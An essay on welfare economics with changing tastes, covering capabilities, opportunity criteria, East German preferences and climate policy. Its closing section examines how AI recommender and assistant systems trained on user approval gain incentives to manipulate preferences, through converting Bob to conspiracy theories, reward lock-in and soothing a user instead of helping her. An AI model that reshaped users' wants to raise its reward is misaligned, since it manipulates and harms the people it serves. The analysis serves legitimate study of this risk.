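Amartya Sen proposed the capability approach in a 1979 lecture. He uses "functionings" to mean things a person does or is, such as being well nourished, reading or taking part in public life. A person's capability is the range of functionings she could achieve. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may be equally undernourished, but only the person who is fasting could eat. Sen also thinks income is a poor measure of capability, since a man who uses a wheelchair may need far more money than his neighbour to get around the same town.

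This standard handles sour grapes well. When a landlord forbids a villager to leave, the villager immediately loses the ability to live elsewhere, and he still lacks it if he later decides that he never wanted to go.

Martha Nussbaum turned the approach into a list of ten central capabilities:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason
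- affiliation with others
- living with other species
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

She holds that a just society brings everyone up to a threshold on each of them, and that plenty of one doesn't make up for too little of another.

Sen has refused to fix a list because he thinks that people should settle it by public discussion and that different purposes call for different lists. But people bring their existing values to such a discussion, so a village that has taught its women not to want schooling might leave schooling out. Nussbaum avoids this by writing the list herself. She argues that people with very different outlooks could accept it because nobody has to use the abilities it protects, so a monk may still fast and a citizen may never vote. However, if she defends the list by saying that people would endorse it on reflection, she is relying on their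 preferences again, and if she says instead that these things are simply good for people, she is doing what Knight called the criticism of values.

I don't think this is a serious problem for the widow, since it takes much less judgement to say that she needs a doctor than that string quartets are better than pop songs. It is more serious for Paul, the artist who could become a banker. He is above any plausible threshold in both careers, and he can't use the list to weigh more money against more creative work.

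The approach is also less helpful when someone changes people's wants without restricting what they can do. A sect leader's followers may be healthy, have savings and be free to leave, even though he has taught them to want his approval above everything else. Nussbaum could say that he has damaged their practical reason, which includes the ability to reflect critically on how to live. That seems the right objection, but many influences shape how people reflect, so she needs to distinguish damage from ordinary influence, and that requires a view about how wants should arise.

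Ruan's August 2026 preprint, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, applies a similar standard to AI systems, which may satisfy wants that they "help to induce". Ruan would value a system by what it adds to people's durable capabilities, compared with what they would have had without it. Durability is a useful requirement because an app that writes all of a man's letters lets him do more this year but may leave him worse off in ten years if he has forgotten how to write. Still, the standard would not count it against a system if it gave him a taste for gossip without reducing any of his abilities.

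### Options for whatever people come to want

Sugden (2004), in *The Opportunity Criterion*, proposed a standard that requires no list of good things. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, he describes it as each person's opportunity to satisfy whatever preferences he wants to act on at the time he faces a choice. In his 2018 book, *The Community of Advantage*, he writes that "more opportunity for that person is better than less" (quoted by Godden). According to LSE's review of the book, Sugden thinks that governments can justify to anyone a policy that increases opportunity, whereas someone who cares little about health might reject a policy to improve it.

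If a cinema opens in Ann's town, she has a new option even if she dislikes films, and she will still have it if she comes to like them. We can say this without predicting her tastes or deciding which ones are better.

Sugden argues that Paul the artist has reason to care about options that only a banker would use, because a person can regard his future preferences as his own, even if he doesn't know what they will be and wouldn't choose them now. Such a person lets himself make future decisions when they arise. Pettigrew has to decide how much weight to give each of Paul's selves, but Sugden treats Paul as one continuing person who takes responsibility for his choices.

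Sugden uses this criterion to defend markets without assuming that people's choices are consistent. In his 2004 model, traders compete to profit from consumers who don't choose rationally, and in equilibrium the economy still satisfies the criterion. Competition limits how much a trader can take from Ann, who lost 5 percent of her tea and coffee at every swap. If she tires of whatever she is used to, she will keep swapping, but rivals could offer the same swap for 4 percent, then 3. Once competition has driven the charge down to the cost of making the exchange, she loses very little by switching back and forth.

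The economist Christian Schubert objects that people sometimes want fewer options in future. A gambler might buy software that blocks betting sites, but another firm will sell him a way round it when he wants to bet. Sugden accepts that markets can't be relied on to satisfy such wishes, and that the criterion may need amending for them. But he thinks such wishes are exceptional, and he doubts that large ranges of choice overwhelm people. Later research failed to replicate a well-known experiment in which shoppers bought less jam when they could sample more kinds, and Wal-Mart and Amazon have done very well by offering enormous ranges.

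Schubert would instead judge institutions by whether they let people try out and learn new preferences. Sugden replies that most people doing their weekly shopping would choose a supermarket that sells everything they normally buy over a shop that sells only a few exotic products they have never tried. This is a good reason not to make learning the main criterion, but it is consistent with Knight's weaker claim that people also care about improving their wants.

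Comparing sets of options is harder when neither contains the other. If the town closes its swimming pool and opens a library, some options disappear and others appear. Counting the options won't work, because it would rank twenty brands of soap above three possible careers. The obvious way to weigh them is by what people want, which brings back the measure Sugden hoped to do without.

A wide set of options only partly protects people from a supplier who shapes their wants. If a company runs a town's only cinema and shows nothing but war films, Sugden can object that the town lacks other films. But suppose the company opens ten screens, shows every kind of film, and uses trailers and posters to keep people coming to the war films. Nobody now lacks an option, and this is a real improvement, because anyone who gets bored of war films or hears a friend praise a comedy can see something else.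 But the trailers still influence what people want to see. Markets supply protection from persuasion only to people who want it, and effective persuasion may stop them wanting it.

In his 2018 book, Sugden asks what could govern people's choices if not ordinary human psychology. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks every outside influence makes a choice less free, but it doesn't help us tell an honest recommendation from a manipulative trailer, because both work through ordinary psychology. His idea of leaving decisions to one's future self is also less attractive if the cinema company has largely formed that self.

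*Taking psychology seriously* calls Sugden's proposal a step in the right direction but says it takes too little from psychology. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden puts opportunity before welfare and before particular parts of welfare, such as health or a feeling of agency. So he has a standard for what governments should offer Paul, but he doesn't claim that it shows whether Paul is better off as a banker.

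### Agreeing on rules before tastes change

Viktor Vanberg (not Christoph Vanberg, who criticised von Weizsäcker's Improvement Axiom) looks for agreement on rules. He builds on James Buchanan, who judged political and economic rules by whether the people living under them could agree to them. People may find it easier to agree on a rule than on an outcome, because they don't know what they will want over the years the rule is in force. Suppose a town is deciding who may use its hall in the evenings. Choir members might want to reserve it for singing. But if the rule will last thirty years, and they may come to prefer boxing, they have a reason to let any group book it.

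In a 2014 paper, Vanberg distinguishes two ways of respecting individuals. Under "utility individualism", economists calculate what is best from people's utilities. Under "choice individualism", which Vanberg favours, they rely on people's actual choices, as long as these are voluntary and informed. He doesn't see changing tastes as an obvious problem for this view, because people can choose only by the preferences they have at the time. Economists can tell people how their tastes are likely to change, but they have no authority to overrule them.

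Information may not be enough, though. In 2013, Scott Halpern and colleagues asked seriously ill patients to choose between care aimed at comfort and care aimed at prolonging life. When the comfort box was already ticked on the form, 77 percent chose comfort, compared with 43 percent when the other box was ticked. The researchers then explained what they had done and let everyone choose again, but only 2 of the 132 patients changed their answers. The patients' choices were now voluntary and informed, yet about a third of them would apparently have chosen differently if the other box had been ticked. Perhaps many had no firm preference to begin with. If so, their consent is weak evidence that the care they chose was better for them.

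A powerful organisation could influence consent to rules in the same way. A company might own a town's newspaper, teach in its schools for a generation, and then ask residents to approve a rule letting it continue doing both. If actual agreement is what counts, the company may already have produced the agreement it needs. We could instead ask what residents would agree to without its influence, but the answer would largely depend on what values we assume they would have.

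People who don't know how their tastes will change have a reason to support rules against deception, since any of them might be the next target. But they have to see the danger, and the company may have taught them that there isn't one. Von Weizsäcker answers that influences on people's preferences are legitimate only if they compete. A second newspaper would help, but competitors can all push people in the same direction, as rival soap advertisers can.

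### A common yardstick for different tastes

Fleurbaey and Tadenuma (2014), in *Universal Social Orderings*, keep people's preferences but add a fixed standard for comparing them. Sen had already found, when comparing living standards between countries, that each of two populations may be better off than the other by its own preferences, and his criterion gave no answer in such cases. Fleurbaey and Tadenuma wanted a ranking that covers every case, including policies that change people's preferences.

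One of their methods is to choose a reference bundle of goods and ask how much of it a person would find exactly as good as what she has. We can apply this to Ann, using packs of tea and coffee as the reference. She starts with 10 cups of tea and 5 of coffee, and her tastes are adapted to this mix. Then she moves to 4.75 cups of tea and 9.5 of coffee, and her tastes adapt to the new one.

| What each pack contains | Packs as good as her old drinks, by her old tastes | Packs as good as her new drinks, by her new tastes | Is she better off? |
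|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tea, 1 coffee | 7.58 | 7.20 | No |
| 2 teas, 1 coffee | 5.00 | 5.46 | Yes |
| 1 tea, 2 coffees | 5.74 | 4.75 | No |

The both-tastes test gives no answer here. This method always gives one, but the answer depends on what we put in the pack. A pack with a lot of tea favours the Ann who prefers coffee, because she needs more packs to be as well off as she is with what she has. Fleurbaey and Tadenuma's other example measures how much money she would need, at fixed reference prices, to do as well by her own tastes, which requires someone to choose the prices.

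To get from individuals to whole societies, Fleurbaey and Tadenuma set out several conditions in a 2009 working paper with the same title. The main ones are:

- When a person's tastes stay the same, the ranking of her situations follows her own preferences.
- Comparisons between people use only the bundles that each finds exactly as good as her own, and not the size of any utility numbers.
- If two people have the same tastes and one has more of everything, a transfer that leaves her still ahead doesn't make things worse.
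- Someone whose goods and tastes are the same in both situations makes no difference to how they compare.
- Doubling a whole population, with the same distribution of goods and tastes, changes nothing.

The second condition avoids the problem that Broome found with rescaling utility. The conditions and a continuity requirement together imply that we must give absolute priority to the worst-off person, then to the next worst-off, and so on. Even a tiny gain for the worst-off person would outweigh any loss to people who remain better off than she is, which is a strong conclusion from such mild conditions. The 2014 version also provides a basis for criteria that add people's situations together.

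None of these conditions determines the reference bundle. Fleurbaey and Tadenuma show that adding a fairness condition about transfers between people who hold goods in the same proportions as the reference bundle leads to the method I used for Ann. But that condition already includes a reference bundle, so we need some other reason for choosing that bundle.

The measure can also be manipulated. Suppose Ann has 10 cups of tea and 5 of coffee but prefers coffee. Her welfare, measured in packs of one cup of tea and one of coffee, is 6.60. If a tea company teaches her to prefer tea, it rises 15 percent to 7.58, though she has the same drinks as before. Her score would stay the same only if the packs contained tea and coffee in the proportions she already has.

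Another difficulty is that some policies, such as climate policies, affect people whose preferences we can't yet know. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2025), in *Universal social welfare orderings and risk*, study this problem and find that no ranking meets minimal requirements of fairness and rationality and also respects everyone's preferences between risky prospects. One response is to drop the rule that a policy is better whenever everyone prefers it in advance.

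### Preferences as evidence

Daniel Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), argues that preferences are often good evidence of what makes people better off, but that satisfying them isn't itself what does so. The evidence is reliable when a person is thinking of her own benefit, knows the relevant facts and is a good judge of what benefits her. Ann's choice of walking shoes probably meets these conditions. When someone takes on a harm to spare a friend, her choice fails the first condition because she isn't aiming at her own good.

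Fanciullo distinguishes genuine desires from behavioural ones, and draws a similar distinction between preferences. A man who loathes the dentist but goes anyway has a behavioural desire to go, because he is motivated to go even though the visit doesn't attract him. Fanciullo argues that choice and welfare are each closely connected to only one of the two kinds of preference. If he is right, a record of what people choose is at best indirect evidence of how well they are doing. Other philosophers hold that welfare consists in satisfying the right preferences. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends this view against several objections, including the objection that economists cannot feasibly reconstruct people's informed preferences.

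Treating preferences as evidence helps with manipulation, because a regulator can discount evidence without proving it wrong, as a jury can with a witness whom one side has coached. He could give less weight to the full seats at the war-film cinema without first showing that war films are bad. But he would then need other evidence, such as people's health, friendships and what they are able to do, so he would need at least a rough idea of what is good for people.

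Paul's case is harder, because nobody manipulated the preferences of either the artist or the banker. Both are well informed and thinking about Paul's own good, and they still disagree. But if preferences are only evidence of what is good for him, the two lives may be about equally good, and both men may be wrong about the difference.

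## How tastes form, and what the missing theory costs policy

Anyone judging a policy needs to know how it will change people's preferences, whether those preferences define welfare or are only evidence of it. For a city council deciding whether to build a tram line, it would help to know whether people who grow up with trams will come to prefer them to cars, how long that will take, and whether they would have lost interest in cars anyway. Economists have no general theory for answering these questions.

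### What a theory of taste change would have to supply

A theory of this kind would need a law of motion, a rule for how tastes change in response to what a person consumes or experiences. Von Weizsäcker assumed one for his theorem rather than deriving it from observation.

The theory would also have to predict the tastes people would have had without the policy. If young people in the tram city buy fewer cars, young people in cities without trams may be buying fewer too. And it would have to distinguish a change in tastes from learning, as when a commuter discovers that the tram is punctual.

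The standards described so far need different parts of such a theory:

| Standard | What it needs to know about taste change |
|---|---|
| Fixed tastes (Stigler and Becker) | Whether apparent changes of taste are really learning or skill |
| Both-tastes test | The tastes people will have with the policy, and those they would have without it |
| Von Weizsäcker's function V | A law of motion under which improvement paths never form a circle |
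| Higher-order preferences | Whether the person will still approve later, and whether her approval rests on knowledge |
| Pettigrew's weighted sum | How strongly her later selves will value each possible life |
| How the want came about | What she would have wanted without the influence, and whether she learned something or only gave up |
| Capabilities or opportunities | Nothing to apply the standard, though forecasts of behaviour still depend on tastes |

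Happiness also belongs in the last row, as Mattauch and Hepburn (2016) point out in *Climate policy when preferences are endogenous*. An official who aims at happiness has to forecast how a policy will change people's tastes, but that change doesn't affect the standard she uses to judge the result.

### Forty-five years of communism

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, used the division of Germany to test whether living under communism changes what people want from the state. The 1945 border had nothing to do with Germans' preferences, and average incomes in the two halves had been almost identical before the war. After 1990, both halves had the same system again. West Germans' preferences are therefore a rough guide to what East Germans would have wanted without communism.

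In 1997 and 2002, a large household survey asked who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, the old, families and people who need care. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln compared the answers of East and West Germans, controlling for age, income, education and occupation. In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely to say that providing this security was only or mostly the state's job. After decades of dictatorship, they had on average come to want more from the state, though the experience might have turned them against it.

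The gap was largest among people who had lived under communism as adults. It was 21 to 49 points for those born in 1930 or earlier, depending on the question, and 3 to 11 points for those born after 1975.

Self-interest explains part of the difference, because the poorer East receives money from the rest of the country. Allowing for these transfers removes about a quarter of the gap on average. Migration might explain some of it too. Around 3 million people left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who stayed may have been fonder of the state to begin with. But migration alone would not explain why the same individuals moved towards Western views between 1997 and 2002.

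Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated from the speed of that movement that the gap would disappear 20 to 40 years after reunification. But when the survey repeated its questions in 2017, most of the gaps had hardly narrowed since 2002. On security for the sick, East Germans were still about 10 points more likely to favour the state, a difference that would take almost another century to close at the same pace. Even among people born in the 1990s, those with a parent from the East gave more pro-state answers to some of the questions. West Germans had meanwhile become more favourable to the state in all five areas, so the comparison group, which was supposed to show what would have happened anyway, was changing too.

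It's also unclear how much of the gap is a difference in tastes. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that East Germans were more likely to believe that social conditions determine how a person's life goes. Someone who believes that poverty is mostly bad luck has a reason to want more public support, even if she and her neighbour care equally about the poor.

### Jobs, mentors and classmates

In *Endogenous Preferences* (1998), Samuel Bowles surveyed evidence on taste formation from several social sciences. He concluded that people acquire preferences mainly through cultural transmission from parents, teachers and others around them. He also discussed studies by the sociologist Melvin Kohn and colleagues, who found that people whose jobs let them use their own judgement came to value independence more in the rest of their lives. Bowles argued that preferences affect other people, so "how we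 acquire them is a matter of public concern", as Mattauch and Hepburn quote him.

Field experiments can distinguish cause from coincidence better than surveys can. In *The Formation of Prosociality*, Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned some German primary-school children from disadvantaged families to a mentoring programme, in which a volunteer, usually a student, spent time with the child every week for a year. They measured prosociality by combining giving in experiments with questions about trust and everyday helpfulness. The mentored children became more prosocial than the others, roughly closing the gap with children from better-off families, and the difference was still there two years after the programme ended.

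Contact between rich and poor can have a similar effect. Rao (2019), in *Familiarity Does Not Breed Contempt*, studied private schools in Delhi after the government made many of them admit poor pupils. Wealthy pupils with poor classmates became more generous and more willing to spend time with poor children. Some of this may be learning, since a pupil who discovers that a poor classmate is good company has corrected a false belief. The greater generosity is harder to explain that way.

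In these studies, people's tastes mostly moved towards what they had lived with, as von Weizsäcker's theory of adaptive tastes predicts. The effect of incentives on tastes is less predictable. *The economics of climate change with endogenous preferences* (Mattauch, Hepburn and colleagues, 2022) cites one study in which people became much less willing to accept a nuclear waste site when offered money for it, which economists call crowding out. It cites another in which Ireland's tax on plastic bags strengthened environmental values, which they call crowding in.

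Persistence also varies. Americans who reached driving age during the 1979 oil crisis were still less likely to drive to work in 2000, according to a study that Mattauch and colleagues cite. In Germany, the gap in views about security for the sick fell by more than a third between 1997 and 2002. It was still 10 points in 2017, but would have been about 3 if past experience faded at a constant rate, as in von Weizsäcker's law.

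A general law of how tastes form would have to explain why tastes changed quickly and then slowly, and why some incentives strengthen a motive that others weaken. It would also have to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. The East German state combined schooling, propaganda, secure jobs and habit, and we can't infer from their joint effect what a tram line would do to people's tastes.

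### Education, and people who plan their own tastes

Governments change tastes without such a law, most obviously through schools. Economists often value education by the extra income it brings. Herbert Gintis objected in *Welfare Criteria with Endogenous Preferences* (1974) that education also forms the preferences people will use to judge their lives. A school that teaches a girl to enjoy mathematics, or to obey without asking why, has affected her welfare even if her salary stays the same.

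Like Knight, Gintis doubted that a match between what people want and what the economy supplies is a sign of success, since people may have shaped their wants to fit the supply. Albert and Hahnel turned this into a theorem about people who foresee how their choices will change them. In their model, what a person does now affects her later personality, skills and values, and therefore what she enjoys. If she expects something to be expensive, she has a reason to cultivate a taste for something else.

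Suppose Ben has 10 hours to divide between music lessons and a film club, and will later have 300 euros a year for concerts and films. Let his later enjoyment be

√(*k* × concerts) + √(*m* × films),

where *k* is the square root of his hours of music lessons and *m* is the square root of his hours at the film club. A concert and a film each cost 10 euros to provide, but the only concert hall in town charges 20.

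| | Hours of music lessons | Hours of film club | Concerts | Films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerts cost 10 euros | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Concerts cost 20 euros, and Ben didn't expect it | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Concerts cost 20 euros, and Ben expected it | 2 | 8 | 3 | 24 |

In the bottom row, Ben's tastes as well as his spending have adjusted to the high price, so he enjoys his evenings more than he would have with the tastes in the middle row. An economist who took his new tastes as given would calculate that he would go to 10 concerts a year at the proper price. She would conclude that the hall's high price had reduced his attendance by 7 concerts a year, when it had really reduced it by 12. Albert and Hahnel argue that such distortions grow over time, as each choice shapes the tastes behind the next one, and that people who treat preferences as fixed will underestimate them.

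Albert and Hahnel don't think that changing tastes alone make markets inefficient. If every price equals the full cost to society and people know how their tastes will change, a competitive market remains Pareto-efficient. Gintis had expected changing tastes to allow several equilibria, and thought that a planning board would have to choose between them. They reply that under their assumptions every one would be efficient. This is only limited reassurance, because two efficient economies can still produce very different kinds of people.

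The result also requires each person to have a single lifetime ranking of all the histories of work and consumption she could have, including their effects on her character. With such a ranking, Ben can compare a life with a trained ear to a life with a trained eye for film, but Paul, the artist who could become a banker, has none.

Gintis's practical objection was that people are uncertain how their choices will change them. Albert and Hahnel assumed perfect knowledge to see what would follow, but conceded that "nobody can hope to specify the precise functional nature" of these effects. A teenager choosing a school, for example, can't know exactly how it will change what they want. So the theorems give a reason to look for distorted tastes wherever prices are wrong, but no way to measure the distortion.

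### Climate policy that changes tastes

Mattauch and Hepburn argue that climate policy can't ignore taste change, because the policy lasts for decades and involves building cities. They cite research on Americans who moved from cities with good public transport to cities where most people drive. These people tended to own fewer cars than their new neighbours, which suggests that they had kept their old preferences. If a tram line also shapes tastes, a planner who assumes fixed tastes will undervalue it, and economists who do the same will overestimate the cost of cutting emissions. Mattauch and Hepburn add that a government can't avoid influencing tastes by doing nothing, because a city without trams shapes them too.

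Mattauch and colleagues later put this into a model with a clean good, a dirty good and a number α, between 0 and 1, for how much people appreciate the clean one. They take the climate target as given and ask what tax would reach it. For one version of their model, with equal prices before tax, people's choices follow the rule

clean / dirty = α/(1 − α) × (1 + tax)².

Suppose the goods are plant-based meals and meat meals, and α starts at 0.3, so 30 percent of meals are plant-based. The government wants to raise that share to half by taxing meat.

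| Effect of the tax on tastes | Tax needed |
|---|---|
| None | 53 percent |
| Crowding in: α rises by 0.01 for every 10 points of tax | About 40 percent |
| Crowding out: α falls by 0.01 for every 10 points of tax | 100 percent |

With this much crowding out, no tax would raise the share to 55 percent, because at high rates each increase weakens people's taste for plant-based meals more than it discourages them from buying meat. Which row applies therefore matters a great deal, and the evidence is mixed. In one study of food purchases that Mattauch and colleagues cite, a carbon price of £19 a ton weakened people's own motivation so much that an increase of up to £48 would be needed to offset the loss. *For climate economics, preferences can and should be treated as endogenous* (Konc, Mattauch and Stern, 2022) reports the opposite effect. In its simulation, people influence one another's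 tastes, and changing preferences made a carbon tax 38 percent more effective.

### Whether any target could be made optimal

A commentary from Resources for the Future, an American research institute, raises a problem for using taste change as a policy. It was a response to two of the institute's economists, but it applies to this debate too. Suppose people emit 100 tons of a pollutant and economists calculate that the best level is 60. The government gets emissions down to 60 by making people care more about the environment. Judged by their new tastes, the best level may be 40. If the government changes their tastes again to reach 40, the best level may then be 25. It is unclear where the government should stop.

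We can see how this happens with some simple numbers. Suppose the first ton is worth almost 100 euros to the people who emit it, and each further ton is worth a euro less, so they stop at 100 tons. Each ton also does harm that others value at 40 euros. The best level is then 60 tons, where one more ton is worth exactly as much as the harm it does. Now let the government change people's tastes:

| Tastes | Emissions if nobody intervenes | Value of the harm from each ton | Best level by these tastes |
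|---|---|---|---|
| Present tastes | 100 | 40 euros | 60 |
| Greener: each ton is worth 40 euros less to the emitter | 60 | 40 euros | 20 |
| Indifferent: nobody minds the pollution | 100 | 0 euros | 100 |
| Finely tuned: people insist on 60 tons and want no more | 60 | 40 euros | 60 |

In the second row, people voluntarily emit 60 tons, the original target, but the target is now 20. The government could avoid this by tuning tastes precisely, as in the bottom row, but it could tune them just as well to 80 tons or 30. It could also "solve" the problem by teaching people not to mind pollution. If the government can choose the tastes, it can make any target optimal, so it can't use those tastes to justify the target.

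This is a strong objection to judging a policy only by the tastes it produces. It is weaker if present tastes count too, because the both-tastes test rules out many targets, though it leaves a range of them undecided. Cutting emissions from 100 tons to 60 is a net gain of 800 euros by present tastes and 2,400 by the greener ones, so the test favours it. Going on to 20 tons would be a loss of 800 euros by present tastes and a gain of 800 by the greener ones, so the test doesn't settle it. And if the government has reached 60 tons, it can't use the test to defend making people indifferent and going back to 100, since that would be a loss by present tastes.

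The objection also assumes that tastes are very easy to change. The East German state controlled the schools and the press for decades, and seven years after it collapsed, East and West Germans' answers differed by about 15 points on average. That is a large effect, but it falls far short of setting tastes at any level the state chooses. To show that the problem matters in practice, a critic would need examples of policies that moved tastes far enough to change the target itself.

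A critic who wants governments to leave tastes alone would also have to say what that means for a council that must build either roads or tramlines. The commentary doesn't take that position. It concedes that schools already teach children to want to be good citizens, and suggests leaving decisions about shaping tastes to a fair and open democratic process. Konc and colleagues also want democratic control, because otherwise special interests may shape people's tastes.

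Supporters of taking taste change into account still need to show whether a particular tax or tram line will make people greener or less green, and by how much, compared with what would have happened anyway. A simulation can't establish that. They also need a target that doesn't depend on the tastes they are changing. Mattauch and colleagues take theirs from national climate policy, but then they need another argument that the target is right. Their comparisons of welfare across different values of α rest on an assumption about scale that they call "heroic". In their model, if the carbon price is too low, a consumer can be better off with dirtier tastes, for the same reason that Ben gains by learning to like films.

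Voting doesn't remove the problem either, because voters' tastes change too. Mattauch and Hepburn suggest that a brave politician could introduce a strict climate policy, expecting voters to approve of it afterwards. That might help the politician get re-elected, but the approval would be weak evidence that the policy was an improvement if the policy itself produced it. The council would do better to point to benefits that people value both before and after the tram line changes their tastes, such as cleaner air. It can't apply this test to people born after the line opens, who will live with it the longest, because they have no earlier tastes to consult.

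## Why a system rewarded for satisfying people may change what they want

An AI system that recommends videos or answers questions may change people's tastes if its designers train it to earn their approval, because it can earn more by changing what they approve of. When a council builds a tram line, by contrast, the aim is to move people around, and any change in their tastes is a side effect.

Designers express what they want from such a system as a reward function, a rule that scores everything the system might do. The score often represents a user's satisfaction, which designers may estimate from clicks, ratings or people's choices between two answers. Training then strengthens any behaviour that scores well, even if nobody intended it and the system doesn't want anything.

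*Recognising the importance of preference change* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 proposal that a machine's "objective is to maximise the realization of human preferences". Russell also saw the danger that a system rewarded for satisfying people's future preferences gains by making those preferences easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues, who include Russell, give the example of a woman who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant's designers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly and is sincerely content. Knight had a similar complaint about firms that profit from changing people's wants.

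### Steps, policies and horizons

Computer scientists usually describe a system's task as a sequential decision problem. At each step the system acts and receives a score, and its action also affects the situation it faces next. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation, and the horizon is the number of steps whose scores count. The best policy has the highest expected total score over the horizon. It may accept a low score now for higher ones later, as a chess player sacrifices a pawn.

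The standard version has a single reward function that never changes. Carroll and colleagues let the system's actions change the reward function. In their model, a person's "cognitive state" is everything that affects how she would score those actions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so she can give the same video different scores in different states. We therefore have to decide which state's reward function to use at each step before adding up a total.

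They define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer about her at that moment. This definition is practical but broad. Her reward function changes when her tastes change, but it may also change when she gets hungry or comes to believe something false.

Three definitions do most of the work:

- A problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.
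- A policy *influences* her if her reward function is likely to develop differently under it than it would if the system did nothing.
- An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that maximises it influences her.

Normative ambiguity is common even when the both-tastes test gives an answer. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an assistant could talk Taylor into either. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would both rather have a career than remain stuck, so helping is clearly an improvement. But each thinks their own career was the best choice, so no policy is best for everyone Taylor might become.

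The second definition compares the system with inaction, so preventing a change also counts as influence. If Bob would have lost interest in gardening on his own and an app keeps him interested, the app has influenced him. The third definition also covers side effects. If designers reward a system only for behaving unpredictably, and unpredictable behaviour happens to unsettle people's preferences, there is an influence incentive even though the reward is not based on preferences.

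### When converting Bob pays

In a numerical example of this, the system chooses at each step whether to show Bob a conspiracy theory or do nothing. If it shows him one, he is a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and if it does nothing, he has his original views at the next step.

| | Score by his original preferences | Score by a conspiracy theorist's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Show him a conspiracy theory | −100 | 100 |
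| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |

The best policy is never to show him any if we judge by his original preferences, but always to show them if we judge by the other set, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose we score each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, and it is roughly what a recommender system maximises if its designers count clicks as they happen. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because Bob still has his original views when he sees it. Each later one scores 100, because by then he likes them.

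| Steps that count | Total for never showing them | Total for always showing them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Converting Bob gives the system a higher total reward than not converting him if it plans at least three steps ahead. If he hated the first step ten times as much and scored it at −1,000, the same would be true if it planned at least 13 steps ahead.

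How low Bob would have to score the first exposure for it to outweigh any later enjoyment depends on the horizon. With one step a day for a year, the score would have to be below −32,750. A defender of real-time reward might say that Bob should score it that low if he really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, so these numbers must be wrong. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting, in which people exaggerate to get their way. If the original Bob may adjust his scores to win, the conspiracy theorist may too, and neither has a reason to stop.

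In another of their examples, a woman would rather the system did nothing, both before and after being influenced. She originally scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and after being influenced she would score them at 25 and 20. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 5 + 5 = 10, but influencing her first and then doing nothing earns 0 + 25 = 25. A system that maximises real-time reward will therefore change her preferences against her wishes.

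The incentive in this example comes entirely from the scale. If we subtract 20 from both of her later scores, she ranks everything as before, but influencing her no longer raises the system's reward. Broome found the same problem in comparing utility across tastes. If the numbers measured how much she likes her life, Bykvist could argue that the change is good for her, whatever she prefers. But clicks and star ratings don't measure that, and a system trained on them will still treat 25 clicks as better than 5.

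A simpler objection to the story about Bob is that conspiracy theories are mostly false. If he has only acquired false beliefs, his tastes may not have changed, and we could score everything by what he would want if he knew the facts. Carroll and colleagues accept that one might do this, but doubt that existing methods can separate beliefs from preferences using only what people click and say. This approach also wouldn't help with a change that involved no false beliefs.

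### Holding people to the preferences they start with

One obvious remedy is to find out what Bob wants at the start and score the system by those preferences at every later step. Changing his mind can't change how the system is scored, so it seems to have no incentive to influence him.

But Bob may already be a conspiracy theorist when the designers measure his preferences. The best policy is then to show him conspiracy theories forever. This keeps him a conspiracy theorist, since in the model he would return to his old views if the system did nothing. If he somehow did return to them and asked the system to stop, the best policy would be to convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Measuring his preferences again every month wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because each time he would say he wanted more of the same.

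Lock-in is a danger for anyone who starts with preferences they might have good reason to abandon. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns what a patient wants in the first week and plans a year of conversations around it. If the patient began by endorsing an unhealthy way of thinking, the chatbot may encourage it long after he would otherwise have started to question it.

Scoring by initial preferences can also lead people away from those preferences. In the AI version of Parfit's case, an assistant could motivate Derek, the would-be poet, to take up poetry, but he would hate it. The best policy by his initial preferences is still to make him a poet and keep encouraging him forever, even though every step scores −10 by the preferences he would then have.

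In a stranger example, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. This result gets a perfect score of 0 by his initial preferences, but −5 by his new ones, because he is anxious and still falls short of his target. Carroll and colleagues admit that the case is implausible, but it shows that a system that ignores changes in preferences may still cause them, because changing what a person wants may be the best way to satisfy his initial preferences.

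### Longer and shorter horizons

Since converting Bob pays only if at least three steps count, designers might try counting fewer. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to support this. It covers problems with finitely many situations, no element of chance and two possible reward functions, where a particular action switches the person from the first to the second and nothing can switch her back. It goes as follows:

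1. Take the highest average score per step that the system could earn in the long run without ever influencing her, judged by her original preferences.
2. Take an average that it could earn in the long run after influencing her, judged by her new preferences.
3. If the second is higher than the first, then once the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward influences her.

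The proof works because the system pays the cost of influencing her once, while the benefit continues for ever. If changing her costs 1,000 points and then yields an extra tenth of a point at every step, it pays for itself after 10,000 steps. (Bob isn't strictly covered, because he can change back, but the same reasoning applies to him.)

This is a precise version of Russell's worry. The system has an incentive to change people only if their new preferences are easier to satisfy, meaning they produce higher scores. The theorem is also about the best possible policy, which a system in training may never discover. Carroll and colleagues say it is still an open question whether real recommender systems find harmful long-term strategies.

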